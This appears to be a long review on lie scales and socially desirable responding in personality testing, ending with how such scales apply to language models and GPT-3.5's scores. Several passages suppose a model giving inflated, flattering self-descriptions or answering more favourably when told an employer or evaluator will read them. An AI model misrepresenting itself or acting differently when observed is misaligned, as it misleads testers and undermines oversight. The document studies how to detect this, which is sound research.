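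The Bidimensional Impression Management Index (BIMI) applies the agentic–communal distinction to impression management alone, with one subscale for agentic claims and one for communal claims. Both subscales were adequately reliable when people answered honestly and when they faked, and the two remained fairly independent in a new sample. The developers also varied the type of job and found that the subscales responded differently, as one would expect if people fit their exaggerations to the audience. For example, applicants have more reason to exaggerate their courage for a job as a bodyguard and their patience for a job in a nursery.

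This distinction is a reason not to rely on a single desirability total for language models. A chatbot trained to be courteous and modest might score high on communal items and low on agentic ones. Its total could then look ordinary even if its communal score were extreme.

### An audience and a belief

People who are managing an impression give more favourable answers when someone important will see them, so researchers can look for impression management by changing the audience, as Paulhus did with his anonymous and public conditions. A tester can do the same with a language model by giving it the same items several times, with one prompt stating that the answers are anonymous and another that an employer will read them. If the ratings are more favourable for the employer, the model's answers depend on the described audience. The tester can establish this without assuming that the model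 has motives, but the result would not show that the change was deliberate.

Comparing public and private conditions is less informative when the model's answers don't change. A prompt can only describe privacy, so the model may answer as if it were being evaluated in both conditions. Training may also have taught it to give the same flattering answer to every audience. The second possibility matters most for an optimization artifact, because the model could seem consistent while behaving much worse than it claims to.

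A respondent can deceive itself only if it holds a belief about itself, and it is doubtful that a language model does. With people, psychologists can compare a self-description with what the person says in private, plans for or bets money on, which gives some evidence of belief apart from the questionnaire. Even in people, though, the self-deception scale does not measure belief alone. In the study by Stöber and colleagues, people trying to look good scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher on self-deceptive enhancement with continuous scoring, although their self-image can hardly have changed between the two questionnaires.

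If a model agrees that its first impressions are always right, a tester can check the claim by having it judge a few hundred short descriptions of people and counting its mistakes. (Overclaiming tests use a related method, with questions about things that do not exist.) If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, its self-description is inflated. But this does not show that the model believes the description, since training could have produced the answer without giving the model any view of itself. A tester can still look for an optimization artifact without deciding whether the model deceives itself.

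## Do lie scales catch people who are faking?

People who try to make a good impression score higher on lie scales on average, as the participants in Stöber and colleagues' experiment did. But some honest people also score high and some fakers don't, so any cut-off used to identify individual fakers will misclassify some people. Sensitivity is the share of fakers who score above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of honest people who score below it.

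Researchers can only work out these shares if they know who is faking. In an instructed-faking experiment, they know because they have people take the test either honestly or with instructions to look good. In a known-groups design, they instead compare people with a strong reason to look good, such as job applicants or parents in a custody dispute, with people who have no such reason.

### Telling people to fake

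In *Detecting Faking on Self-Report Measures Using the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*, Vispoel, Kilinc and Schneider (2023) had 448 college students answer the BIDR honestly and then answer it again. The second time, half tried to give the best possible impression, as if applying for a job they badly wanted, and half tried to give the worst.

Among the 224 students who tried to look good, the average impression management score rose from 80 to 120, on a scale that runs from 20 to 140. Vispoel and colleagues report an effect of 1.69 standard deviations, which matches the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the students' individual changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores themselves gives an effect of about 2.2.

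A cut-off of 109 best separated honest answers from faked ones. It caught 176 of the 224 fakers (sensitivity .79) and wrongly flagged 6 of 224 honest respondents (specificity .97). The 48 fakers it missed averaged 88, not far above the honest average. Vispoel and colleagues attribute this to students who understood the instructions but couldn't fake effectively, though some may not have tried very hard.

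These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Vispoel and colleagues chose the cut-off that made the fewest mistakes on these answers. It would probably make more mistakes in a new sample.

The main summary of such experiments for the MMPI-2 is a 2002 meta-analysis by Baer and Miller, which pooled studies comparing people who took the test under standard instructions with people told to under-report. According to *Detecting underreport in real-world assessment contexts* (Gonzalez, Novo and Farrajota, 2022), the two groups differed by an average of 1.25 standard deviations on the test's under-reporting measures, and the results suggested that L and K detect under-reporting accurately.

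A difference of 1.25 standard deviations is large by psychology's usual standards, but it leaves a lot of overlap between the scores of fakers and honest people. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would then catch about 73 per cent of the fakers and wrongly flag about 27 per cent of the honest people. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the honest people would catch only about 35 per cent of the fakers.

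Research on the later editions also finds that the scales respond to faking. In *Validity of the MMPI-2-RF (Restructured Form) L-r and K-r Scales*, Sellbom and Bagby reanalysed three older samples and found significant differences on the revised L and K scales. But a significant difference between averages doesn't show how many individuals a cut-off would classify correctly.

In *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 484 students and online participants to answer honestly, exaggerate problems or hide them. Both kinds of faking raised scores on the scales meant to detect them, by 1.04 to 4.87 standard deviations. That range covers both tests and both kinds of faking, so the upper end is not a reasonable estimate for L or K. In the BIDR experiment, the impression management scale was better at detecting students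 who tried to look bad (93 per cent of classifications were correct) than students who tried to look good (88 per cent).

### Volunteers and real applicants

A student told to make the best possible impression in a study has little reason to hold back, because she loses nothing if the researcher doesn't believe her claim that she has never lied. A job applicant wants the employer to believe him, so he may admit to some small faults, and a lie scale that easily detects the student could miss him.

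The honest condition may also make the scale look more accurate than it is. Students who answer for course credit can admit small faults without consequences. Honest applicants might be more guarded about the same faults or have fewer of them. In either case, more of these applicants would score above a cut-off derived from students. An experiment of this kind can therefore overestimate both sensitivity and specificity.

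The design can make a scale look worse than it is, because some participants don't follow instructions. Guenole, Brown and Lim, in *Can faking be measured with dedicated validity scales?*, gave the BIDR to 516 people in Britain under both honest and faking instructions. Scores in the faking condition had two peaks, one of which resembled the honest scores. Guenole and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for two groups, people who had faked and people who had answered as usual.

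The model put about 31 per cent of the participants in the second group. When Guenole and colleagues analysed everyone together, impression management scores rose by about 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 among the people who had apparently followed the instructions. The lower figure reflects both how the scale responds to faking and the fact that some participants didn't fake. Other experiments may have the same problem without anyone having checked for it.

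Faking also strengthened the correlation between the two halves of the BIDR, self-deceptive enhancement and impression management. Among the people who followed the instructions, the correlation was .27 when they answered honestly and .79 when they faked. Vispoel and colleagues found a similar increase, from .38 to .70. People who are trying to look good seem to choose the favourable answer to almost every item, whichever kind of deception it was written to measure. This is further evidence that the self-deception half does not measure belief alone.

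Known-groups studies don't need to instruct anyone to fake, because the people in them have real jobs or custody at stake. But the researchers don't know who faked. They only expect faking to be more common in one group than in another, which is why Gonzalez and colleagues call their version a differential prevalence design.

One study compared MMPI-2 scores from 339 people who took the test purely for research, 344 people undergoing recruitment or assessment by an organization, and 695 mental health outpatients. These samples excluded people who skipped many items or answered inconsistently. The organizational group had the highest rate of apparent under-reporting. The rule that best distinguished the three groups required a T score of at least 65 on L, K and S together.

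People who met this rule also reported fewer symptoms on the clinical scales. Gonzalez and colleagues had predicted this, but better health among the job candidates would produce the same result. The organizational group was also younger than the research group, and 92 per cent of it was male, compared with 38 per cent of the research group. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and education when they compared the groups' averages, but this adjustment doesn't remove a difference in health.

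Known-groups studies should also find smaller differences than experiments do, even if the scale works equally well in both. Baer and Miller estimated that about 30 per cent of people under-report in settings such as personnel selection and custody evaluations. If under-reporting raises each of those people's scores by 1.25 standard deviations, and the other 70 per cent answer honestly, the group's average rises by only 0.3 × 1.25, or about 0.4 standard deviations. A small difference between applicants and other people may therefore mean that few applicants faked, rather than that the scale missed those who did.

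### Fakers who know about the scale

In coaching studies, researchers warn participants that the test contains validity scales, or explain how these work, before asking them to fake. Such coaching ought to be a serious problem for L, whose purpose is easy to guess even without it.

A milder version of coaching was part of a 1995 experiment by Paulhus, Bruce and Trapnell. They randomly assigned 370 students to seven sets of instructions and gave them the BIDR with dichotomous scoring. Vispoel and colleagues report the average impression management scores, including these:

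| Instruction | Average score (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Respond honestly | 5.3 |
| Fake the best candidate | 14.1 |
| Fake good without arousing suspicion | 12.0 |
| Play up your good points | 10.8 |
| Be somewhat modest | 5.1 |

Asking students to fake without arousing suspicion reduced the rise over the honest average by about a quarter, from 8.8 points to 6.7. They still scored far above that average, but the reduction could matter a great deal for a fixed cut-off. In a separate study, Vispoel and colleagues found that 14 was the best cut-off for dichotomous scores. Students who faked without restraint averaged just above 14, while those who tried to avoid suspicion averaged two points below it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rating scales.

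Nobody told the students in the 1995 experiment how a lie scale works, so a full explanation might have lowered their scores further. But coaching doesn't always defeat a validity scale. Hawes and Boccaccini (2009), in *Detection of Overreporting of Psychopathology on the Personality Assessment Inventory*, pooled studies of three measures of exaggerated symptoms on another clinical test, and all three strongly predicted faking by both coached and uncoached participants. That may not carry over to L, because people can admit to a few common faults without having to guess which symptoms real patients rarely report, as they must when exaggerating an illness.

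Testers sometimes warn people not to fake their answers. *Warning Against Faking* (Su, 2016) describes such warnings as an apparently effective way to reduce inflated personality scores in settings such as hiring. If an applicant's lie score falls after a warning, the applicant may have become more honest or just more careful. The trait scores can help distinguish the two. An applicant who has become more honest should also describe himself as less conscientious and less calm, while one who is protecting a flattering profile will lower only the lie score.

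A language model trained on descriptions of the MMPI may be like a coached respondent, so a low lie score would be weaker evidence that it answered frankly than the same score from someone who had never heard of the scale.

### The Marlowe–Crowne scale or the BIDR?

Lanz and colleagues cite two studies that reached opposite conclusions about which desirability scale detects faking better. In a 2016 study by Lambert, Arbuckle and Holden, the Marlowe–Crowne scale did better than the BIDR. Bensch and colleagues found in a 2019 study that the BIDR could detect faking, while other scales, including the Marlowe–Crowne, could not.

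Lambert and colleagues compared the Marlowe–Crowne scale with the impression management half of the BIDR, which has similar items. They scored the BIDR dichotomously, although some of the research described earlier favours continuous scoring. This choice alone is unlikely to explain the conflict, because when Vispoel and colleagues tested both methods on people trying to look good, dichotomous scoring classified 87.7 per cent correctly and continuous scoring 88.0 per cent.

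Lanz and colleagues also count *Do Phantom Questions Measure Social Desirability?* (Franzen and Mader, 2019) as evidence for the Marlowe–Crowne scale. That study doesn't help much in choosing between the two, because it compared the Marlowe–Crowne scale with phantom questions, which offer nonexistent things as possible answers. In an online study of 365 students, a short version of the Marlowe–Crowne scale was best at detecting socially desirable responding. The phantom questions didn't detect it at all, and students who claimed to know the invented things simply tended to know less.

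Each scale has one direct comparison in its favor, so there is no good reason to treat either as the better detector in general. A tester would do better to choose the scale with evidence from similar respondents and circumstances.

### How many of the flagged people are faking?

Most of the people a lie scale flags may be honest, even when the scale has good sensitivity and specificity. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 job applicants, of whom 10 per cent are faking, a scale with a sensitivity of .70 and a specificity of .85 would flag 70 fakers and 135 honest applicants.

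1. Of the 100 fakers, the scale flags 70 and misses 30.
2. Of the 900 honest applicants, it wrongly flags 15 per cent, which is 135 people.
3. It therefore flags 205 people altogether, and 70 of them are faking. That is about 34 per cent.

An employer who rejected everyone with a high score would turn away almost two honest applicants for every faker. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are nine times as many honest applicants to make mistakes about. In general, if b is the base rate, meaning the share of people who are faking:

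Share of flagged people who are faking = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

With the same scale, the result depends heavily on b:

| Base rate of faking | Fakers flagged, per 1,000 people | Honest people flagged, per 1,000 people | Share of flagged people who are faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| 10% | 70 | 135 | 34% |
| 30% | 210 | 105 | 67% |
| 50% | 350 | 75 | 82% |

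If 30 per cent of people fake, as Baer and Miller estimate, two out of three flagged people would be faking. Experiments often have equal numbers of honest and faked answers, as the BIDR experiment did. Vispoel and colleagues call this a stricter test than real life, because overall accuracy improves when fewer people fake. Overall accuracy does improve, but a flagged person is then more likely to be honest. Overall accuracy can also be high without detecting any faking. If only 10 per cent of people fake, a tester who never flags anybody is right 90 per cent of the time.

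A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms. If the scores in the invented example follow bell curves with equal spread, a cut-off with a specificity of .95 would have a sensitivity of about .47. The scale would then flag 47 fakers and 45 honest people, so about half of the flags would be correct, but more than half of the fakers would go undetected. Requiring high scores on several scales has a similar effect. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that an employer with many applicants and few places might accept the false alarms from a single scale, while a court or clinic should try much harder to avoid them.

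Guenole and colleagues recommend treating a high BIDR score as a reason to look for other evidence, for instance by comparing the person's self-description with how other people describe them. Given the figures above, a single flag doesn't justify much more than that when faking is uncommon. These scales detect faking in people best when fakers exaggerate freely and don't know about the scale, faking is fairly common, and the cut-off is based on the scores of honest respondents in similar circumstances.

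Testers of language models don't have such a group of honest respondents, and they don't know the base rate. It could be very high, because developers train most assistants in similar ways. If 95 per cent of assistants gave inflated self-descriptions, and a scale had the same sensitivity and specificity as in the example, about 99 per cent of the flagged models would have inflated profiles, but so would 87 per cent of the models that passed. A tester who trusted a profile because of its low lie score would usually be wrong.

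## Does a high score mean distortion or real virtue?

A person who never gossips and a person who gossips daily but denies it will both mark "I don't gossip about other people's business" as true. The first answer reflects real virtue (substance), while the second reflects distortion (style). Psychologists can't tell them apart from the questionnaire alone, so they need outside evidence, such as ratings by people who know the respondent, job performance or observed conduct.

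### Two ways to test a lie scale

One way to tell distortion from virtue is to treat the lie score as a suppressor, as Meehl and Hathaway did with the MMPI's K scale, and check whether the corrected trait score agrees better with an outside criterion. Agreement should rise if the lie score measures only bias, but it may fall if the lie score also measures the trait.

A lie score can also be useful as a moderator, meaning that trait scores predict the criterion less well among people with high lie scores. This is closer to how clinicians use L, since they don't adjust the other scores but decide how far to trust them. Researchers usually test for moderation with a regression:

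y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂s + b₃xs

Here y is the criterion, x is the trait score and s is the lie score, all standardized. The slope for the trait score is b₁ + b₃s, so it changes with the lie score unless b₃ is zero.

Suppose x is conscientiousness, y is a supervisor's rating, b₁ is .30 and b₃ is −.10. Each extra standard deviation of conscientiousness then predicts a rating .40 higher for employees whose lie scores are one standard deviation below average, but only .20 higher for those whose lie scores are one standard deviation above. The second group's conscientiousness scores are less informative, so an employer would have some reason to discount them.

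Comparing the correlations in a high-scoring and a low-scoring group is simpler but can mislead. People with high lie scores often have trait scores bunched near the favourable end, which lowers the correlation even when the slope is the same in both groups.

A scale might identify profiles that deserve less trust without showing how many points to subtract from their scores.

### Spouses and acquaintances as judges

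McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, tested the Marlowe–Crowne scale and the Eysenck lie scale as suppressors. They had 215 adults aged 27 to 89 rate their own neuroticism, extraversion and openness, and compared the answers with ratings by their spouses. Correcting the self-ratings for the lie scores lowered their agreement with the spouses' ratings in most cases.

*Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) reports that self-descriptions and spouse ratings of neuroticism correlated .58 before the Marlowe–Crowne correction and .49 after it. Marlowe–Crowne scores correlated −.49 with self-described neuroticism. By the suppression formula, a pure measure of bias with that correlation would have raised the agreement to about .67. The fall to .49 implies that spouses also rated high scorers as less neurotic, with a correlation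 of roughly −.3 between Marlowe–Crowne scores and spouse-rated neuroticism.

McCrae and Costa took this as evidence that the scores reflect real traits, and questioned the widespread practice of correcting scores for lying or defensiveness. Their results for the other two traits are weak evidence either way, because Marlowe–Crowne scores correlated only .15 with extraversion and −.13 with openness. With correlations that small, even a perfect suppressor would have raised the agreement by only about 1 per cent.

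The argument relies on the spouses' ratings being free of the bias in the self-descriptions. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues tested this with 70 couples in Iceland. One partner in each couple gave a self-description, the other rated that partner, and both answered the Marlowe–Crowne scale about themselves. These are the correlations:

| Trait | Own lie score with self-description | Spouse's lie score with spouse's rating of partner |
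|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −.38 | −.27 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .12 |
| Openness | .02 | .16 |
| Agreeableness | .48 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .33 |

Spouses who claimed more virtue for themselves also rated their partners more favorably. A woman's claim that she is always courteous doesn't describe how nervous her husband is, so Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues conclude that a tendency to give socially desirable answers affected both sets of ratings.

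Alternatively, the flattering ratings could be accurate, since considerate people may choose calm and considerate partners or be easier to stay calm around. The sample is also small, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

Spouses' bias could explain the drop from .58 to .49 only if partners also resembled each other in how much they exaggerate. If only the person giving the self-description exaggerated, correcting for it should have improved the agreement. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues make this point and acknowledge that 70 couples are too few to demonstrate the pattern. Their study weakens the case that high scores reflect real virtue, but it doesn't show that the correction works.

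For *On the invalidity of validity scales*, Piedmont, McCrae and colleagues (2000) had 178 volunteers complete two personality questionnaires and had two acquaintances rate each volunteer. Several types of validity scale had no practical use in this sample, and a partial replication with 1,728 people also found no consistent support for them. Piedmont and colleagues advised psychologists to limit their use of validity scales and showed how acquaintances' ratings could help to judge whether a self-description is sound.

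Costa and McCrae had already acted on this view when they left scales for socially desirable responding out of the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, a 240-item Big Five questionnaire. They cited their 1983 study among their reasons.

The volunteers in these studies had little reason to look good, and McCrae and Costa acknowledged that theirs were anonymous and had no motive to distort their answers. Results can differ when people have a motive. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Topping and O'Gorman in which people's self-descriptions agreed less with other people's ratings when they were told to fake good. Faking can therefore make trait scores less accurate, but the experiment doesn't show that a lie scale can correct them.

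### Lie scores and job performance

Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, pooled the research on whether lie scales help employers correct job applicants' scores. Scores on these scales did not predict school success, task performance, counterproductive behaviour or job performance. Removing the influence of social desirability from Big Five scores did not reduce how well they predicted job performance.

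That result shows that employers have little to gain from the correction, but it doesn't rule out style. A suppressor that correlates only weakly with the trait score can't improve a prediction much, even if it measures only bias.

Ones and colleagues also found that lie scores were related to real differences in emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and conscientiousness. Conscientious people tend to do better at work, so lie scores should predict job performance at least slightly, and it is puzzling that they don't. Perhaps lie scales also measure something that predicts worse performance.

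Connelly and Chang (2016) found evidence of this in *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*. They combined earlier results on self-ratings, ratings by other people, desirability scales and performance, and used a statistical model to separate two influences on self-ratings. The first is the person's actual traits. If Anna, her sister and a colleague all describe Anna as organized, their agreement is evidence of a trait. The second is the person's way of describing themselves, which psychologists call method variance. If Anna rates herself more favourably than the others do on organization, calmness and kindness alike, the excess comes from this second influence.

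People whose answers showed more of this self-report method variance performed worse, and the variance would weaken the relation between self-reported traits and performance. Desirability scores partly reflected it, so the scales are sensitive to inflated answers. But the scores reflected conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness even more strongly. Correcting for the lie score would therefore remove some inflation, but also a good deal of real variation in personality.

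If the trait part of a lie score predicts better performance and the inflated part predicts worse, the two may cancel out and leave the whole score unrelated to performance. This could explain the puzzle in the earlier results.

Lanz and colleagues object that people who supply such ratings usually like the person they are rating. Anna's sister may share Anna's flattering view of herself, and the model would count some of that shared flattery as a trait. This would overstate substance relative to style. Outsiders may also be poor judges of honesty in particular. Lanz and colleagues add that the analysis covers only one desirability scale, the BIDR.

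### Do trait scores predict less well among high scorers?

Most of this evidence concerns suppression. McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance*, looked for studies that tested validity scales as suppressors or moderators in applied assessment. They searched five areas: personality assessment, the workplace, emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic settings such as prisons and courts. They found only 41 usable studies among about 4,000 candidates.

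Only the first two areas had enough studies to draw a conclusion, and support for the scales there was weak. *Response bias* (2010), a forensic psychology blog's summary of the review, notes that the review included no studies of real criminal court or child custody proceedings. A few studies suggested that random or careless answering might be a source of bias, but this is a different problem from flattering answers.

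McGrath and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results. The scales may not detect bias well, the criteria may be inadequate, or the share of biased respondents may be too high or too low for a scale to help. They also point out that false positives do harm. According to the blog's summary, minority applicants tend to score higher on positive impression management, so employers who screen with such scales reject a disproportionate number of them.

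Rohling and colleagues objected strongly to the review, as Erard (2012) describes in *Introduction to Assessment Special Section on Validity Scales in Personality Testing*. They argued that it had missed at least five studies showing moderation and had treated evidence about under-reporting scales as relevant to over-reporting scales. The same caution applies to defenders of lie scales, since proof that a test detects exaggerated illness doesn't show that L detects exaggerated virtue.

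Leslie Morey makes a more basic objection in *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*. He argues that moderated regression has serious limitations when applied to field data, meaning scores from people taking a test for practical purposes. Morey wrote the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI), a clinical questionnaire with its own validity scales, and he adds that the available PAI studies show moderation despite these limitations.

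The regression example above shows how easily a study could miss a real effect. If the trait and lie scores are uncorrelated and roughly bell-shaped, the moderation accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in supervisors' ratings. A researcher would need about 700 employees for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Measurement error raises the number needed, because errors in both scores carry over into their product. If the example describes error-free scores and the actual scales have reliabilities of .80 and .70, the product's reliability is only about .56, and the researcher would need roughly 1,300 employees.

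The effect also shrinks when faking is uncommon. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the scale flagged 205 people, but 135 of them, about two-thirds, had answered honestly. Even if faking made an applicant's trait score useless for prediction, the slope among the flagged people would fall by only about a third. A non-significant result from a few hundred applicants is therefore weak evidence about whether the scale works.

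A negative result from a study with poor statistical power is uninformative, but that doesn't show that validity scales work. Morey relies on the PAI data to show that they do. Erard reports that Morey reanalysed the one forensic study in the review, a 2006 study of defensive answering and institutional misconduct by Edens and Ruiz, and found that it supports the use of validity scales. This evidence is more relevant to lie scales than most of the defence, because it concerns people who minimize their problems. But it is one study of one test, and Morey, who reanalysed it, is the test's author.

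Erard also describes field evidence on over-reporting. In a very large sample of disability claimants, about a quarter scored above the recommended cut-offs on several MMPI-2-RF over-reporting scales. Their clinical scores were less closely related to other relevant questionnaires than those of the remaining claimants, as we would expect if the over-reporting scales act as moderators. But the comparison questionnaires were also self-reports, so this result doesn't show how well the clinical scores predicted behaviour.

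Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues cite a 2007 paper in which Holden concluded that socially desirable responding does moderate the validity of personality scales, both in experiments and outside them. The case against moderation is therefore weaker than it might seem from the review's 41 studies, though researchers have shown moderation for only a few scales and settings.

### Are high scorers more generous?

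Ratings by spouses and supervisors are still opinions. Lanz and colleagues instead used behaviour as the criterion, in a meta-analysis of six economic games. In the best known of these, the dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. If the money is real, whatever the first person gives away is money they could have kept.

Lanz and colleagues reasoned that lie scores should correlate negatively with generosity if high scorers overstate their virtues and fail to live up to them (the style reading), and positively if they are as considerate as they claim (the substance reading). Across 41 samples and 8,980 people, the correlation was .04 (95 per cent confidence interval .01 to .07), which accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variance in generosity.

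It stayed small in every subset (some samples don't appear in every comparison because of missing or combined data):

| Subset | Samples | Correlation with generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 29 | .02 |
| Hypothetical money | 9 | .07 |
| Online | 14 | .02 |
| In person | 24 | .04 |
| BIDR | 11 | .05 |
| Marlowe–Crowne scale | 13 | .03 |
| Social Desirability Scale-17 | 8 | .01 |
| Other scales | 9 | .06 |

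In six samples with separate scores for the two halves of the BIDR, the correlations were .07 for impression management and .03 for self-deceptive enhancement.

Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales probably measure a blend of style (exaggeration) and substance (real virtue), and that researchers should stop using them to measure bias. The results count against a strong version of the substance reading. They are less of a problem for the style reading, because people who exaggerate their virtues aren't necessarily mean.

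Two people who each give away 3 euros can differ greatly in how generous they claim to be. If the tendency to exaggerate is unrelated to generosity, a scale that measures only exaggeration will have zero correlation with giving. To predict a negative correlation, one must also assume that exaggerators are less generous than other people. A correlation near zero is therefore compatible with a scale that measures only exaggeration as well as with one that measures both exaggeration and real virtue.

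### Could style and substance have cancelled out?

For a blend to give a correlation near zero, the two parts could pull in opposite directions. Suppose a lie score reflects a generous disposition and a tendency to exaggerate, and that these are unrelated to each other. Its correlation with giving is then:

r = (w₁ × r₁) + (w₂ × r₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the lie score's correlations with the disposition and with exaggeration, while r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the disposition and exaggeration with giving. If w₁ is .50 and r₁ is .20, the disposition contributes .10. If w₂ is .40 and r₂ is −.15, exaggeration subtracts .06. The total is .04, as in the meta-analysis.

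The same number can also arise without cancellation. If w₁ is just .20, r₁ is still .20, and exaggeration has no relation to giving, the total is again .04. So the average correlation doesn't show whether a scale has two opposing parts or barely measures generosity at all.

The spread of results also makes it unlikely that large opposing effects are cancelling out, though small ones, like those in the example, remain possible. Large effects would have to stay balanced across scales with different items, several games, and both real and hypothetical money. Where the balance shifted, some samples should show clearly positive correlations and others clearly negative ones. But the scales' average correlations ranged only from .01 to .06, and Lanz and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a comparable new study would probably lie between −.04 and .12.

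The correlation was higher in games with hypothetical money than in games with real money, which gives the style reading some support. Promising imaginary money costs nothing and looks generous, so exaggeration should raise the correlation in hypothetical games. Lanz and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant, but only nine samples used hypothetical money and the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap. Playing online, which is more anonymous than playing in a laboratory, made no significant difference.

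Lanz and colleagues describe a study that comes closer to separating the two parts. Müller and Moshagen (2019) had people play both a hypothetical dictator game and one with real money. People with higher impression management scores had a larger gap between what they said they would give and what they actually gave, as expected if they were partly trying to look good. But they also behaved less dishonestly in a cheating task, so high scores went with some real honesty too.

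### Do high scorers cheat less?

Cheating tasks test honesty more directly than the dictator game does. In a typical version, a person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether any one report is false, but they can see whether a group reports more high numbers than chance would produce.

*Dishonest responding or true virtue* (Zettler, Hilbig and colleagues, 2015) compared scores on the BIDR's impression management scale with behaviour in an anonymous cheating task for money. Participants had answered the scale in ordinary research conditions, with no particular reason to impress anyone. Low scorers cheated more than high scorers, the opposite of what we would expect if a high score mainly indicated dishonesty.

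De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig (2014), in *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, proposed that the impression management scale mainly measures honesty-humility, a trait from a six-factor alternative to the Big Five. They collected data from 1,106 students and from friends, relatives or partners who knew them well. People who score high on honesty-humility also tend to score higher on impression management, which makes sense if many of them truthfully report that they obey laws and don't gossip.

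Others think the scale measures self-control. In *Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception*, Uziel (2014) compared how people described themselves with how they described their ideal selves, and had 70 pairs of people rate each other. In this view, high scorers restrain themselves around other people, so someone who holds her tongue can truthfully deny gossiping. The same restraint could also help her manage an interviewer's impression of her, so self-control doesn't guarantee candour.

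Zettler and colleagues limit their conclusion to situations in which people have little reason to look good. High scores may mean something else among job applicants. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, Lönnqvist, Paunonen and colleagues (2007) tested two groups of army officer trainees, with 57 and 62 members, as applicants and again three years later, and found signs of both distortion and real virtue. The trainees generally scored higher as applicants, which suggests that they adjusted their answers to the occasion. But those who had scored higher than their fellow applicants tended to remain high scorers.

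A stable ranking is consistent with either a lasting virtue or a lasting habit of exaggeration, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which a given trainee had. The same ambiguity arises with a language model if training has made it both more considerate and more inclined to say that it is.

Lanz and colleagues recommend that researchers interested in honesty-humility or self-control measure those traits directly. This makes sense for anonymous volunteers, but a job applicant can fake an honesty questionnaire too. An employer would learn more about an applicant's honesty from a record of what that person has done.

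## What do language models score on existing lie scales?

Language models have scored far above the human average on some lie scales, near the average on others and at the minimum on one. GPT-3.5 alone produced most of that range, so differences in frankness between models can't fully explain it.

### One model, opposite results

In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a series of psychological tests in the summer of 2023, when it was one of the models behind ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but its scores illustrate how a lie scale can mislead.

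GPT-3.5 usually responded to personal questions by stating that it was an AI, so Speed first asked it to pretend that it wasn't. When she asked how it was choosing its answers, it sometimes described a persona made up of positive human traits and sometimes replied that it was answering as a human would.

On the BIDR, the model's impression management scores were above the human average and its self-deceptive enhancement scores were below it. People who fake their answers usually raise both scores. The mixed result would fit an assistant trained to be polite and to hedge, since the impression management items are about good conduct and the self-deceptive enhancement items are about certainty and self-control.

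Speed also gave the model the MMPI-2 once, on 12 June 2023. These are its T scores on the main validity scales:

| Scale | T score | Effect of answering "true" regardless of content |
|---|---|---|
| L | 35 | Lowers the score |
| K | 30 | Lowers the score |
| S | 30 | Lowers the score |
| TRIN | 120 | Raises the score |
| F | 98 | Raises the score |
| VRIN | 61 | Little effect |

GPT-3.5's L, K and S scores were the lowest possible, but this may reflect a tendency to answer "true" rather than a willingness to admit faults. The model answered "true" to 77 per cent of the MMPI-2 items, and nearly all the L and K items add to the score only when answered "false". Its TRIN score was also far above the limit of 80. Read as admissions of fault, the three low scores would conflict with the BIDR result, which suggested that the model was hiding its faults.

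The BIDR is less vulnerable to acquiescence, though not immune, because half of its items are reversed. Speed reports an impression management score of 0 for another model, which is only possible with dichotomous scoring, since 20 ratings of at least 1 add up to at least 20. Under that method, acquiescence could have raised GPT-3.5's impression management score, but it would also have raised its self-deceptive enhancement score, which was low. The model must therefore have been responding partly to what the items said.

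The same is probably true of its L score. If the model had answered "true" 77 per cent of the time regardless of content, its expected L score would have been 15 × 0.23, or about 3.5, and its chance of answering "true" to all 15 items would have been 0.77¹⁵, or about 2 per cent. GPT-3.5 apparently agreed with the L items even more readily than with the rest of the test, possibly because most people sometimes want to swear and a model imitating an ordinary person would admit to it. The low L score would then reflect both a habit of agreeing and a realistic imitation of a person, neither of which is evidence of frankness.

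Speed acknowledges that the TRIN score makes the results questionable but interprets them anyway, partly because VRIN was in the normal range. But VRIN checks for random answers, so a normal score doesn't rule out a tendency to agree with everything. Speed concludes that the profile, if valid, shows significant psychopathology, with T scores of 96 for schizophrenia and 81 for psychasthenia. A model that agrees with most descriptions of symptoms would also score high on these scales, so the profile is better left uninterpreted.

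She tried to repeat the MMPI-2 on 28 July, but by then the model had begun refusing to pretend, and she stopped at item 190.

### Did the lie scores track the flattering profiles?

GPT-3.5's impression management score did not rise and fall with the favourability of its Big Five profile, as it should have if impression management were making the profile look better. The model gave its most favourable profile on 9 June, when its impression management score was not particularly high. That score peaked on 10 July, when the profile was more moderate. This is weak evidence because there were so few sessions, but it does not support using the BIDR score to correct the profile.

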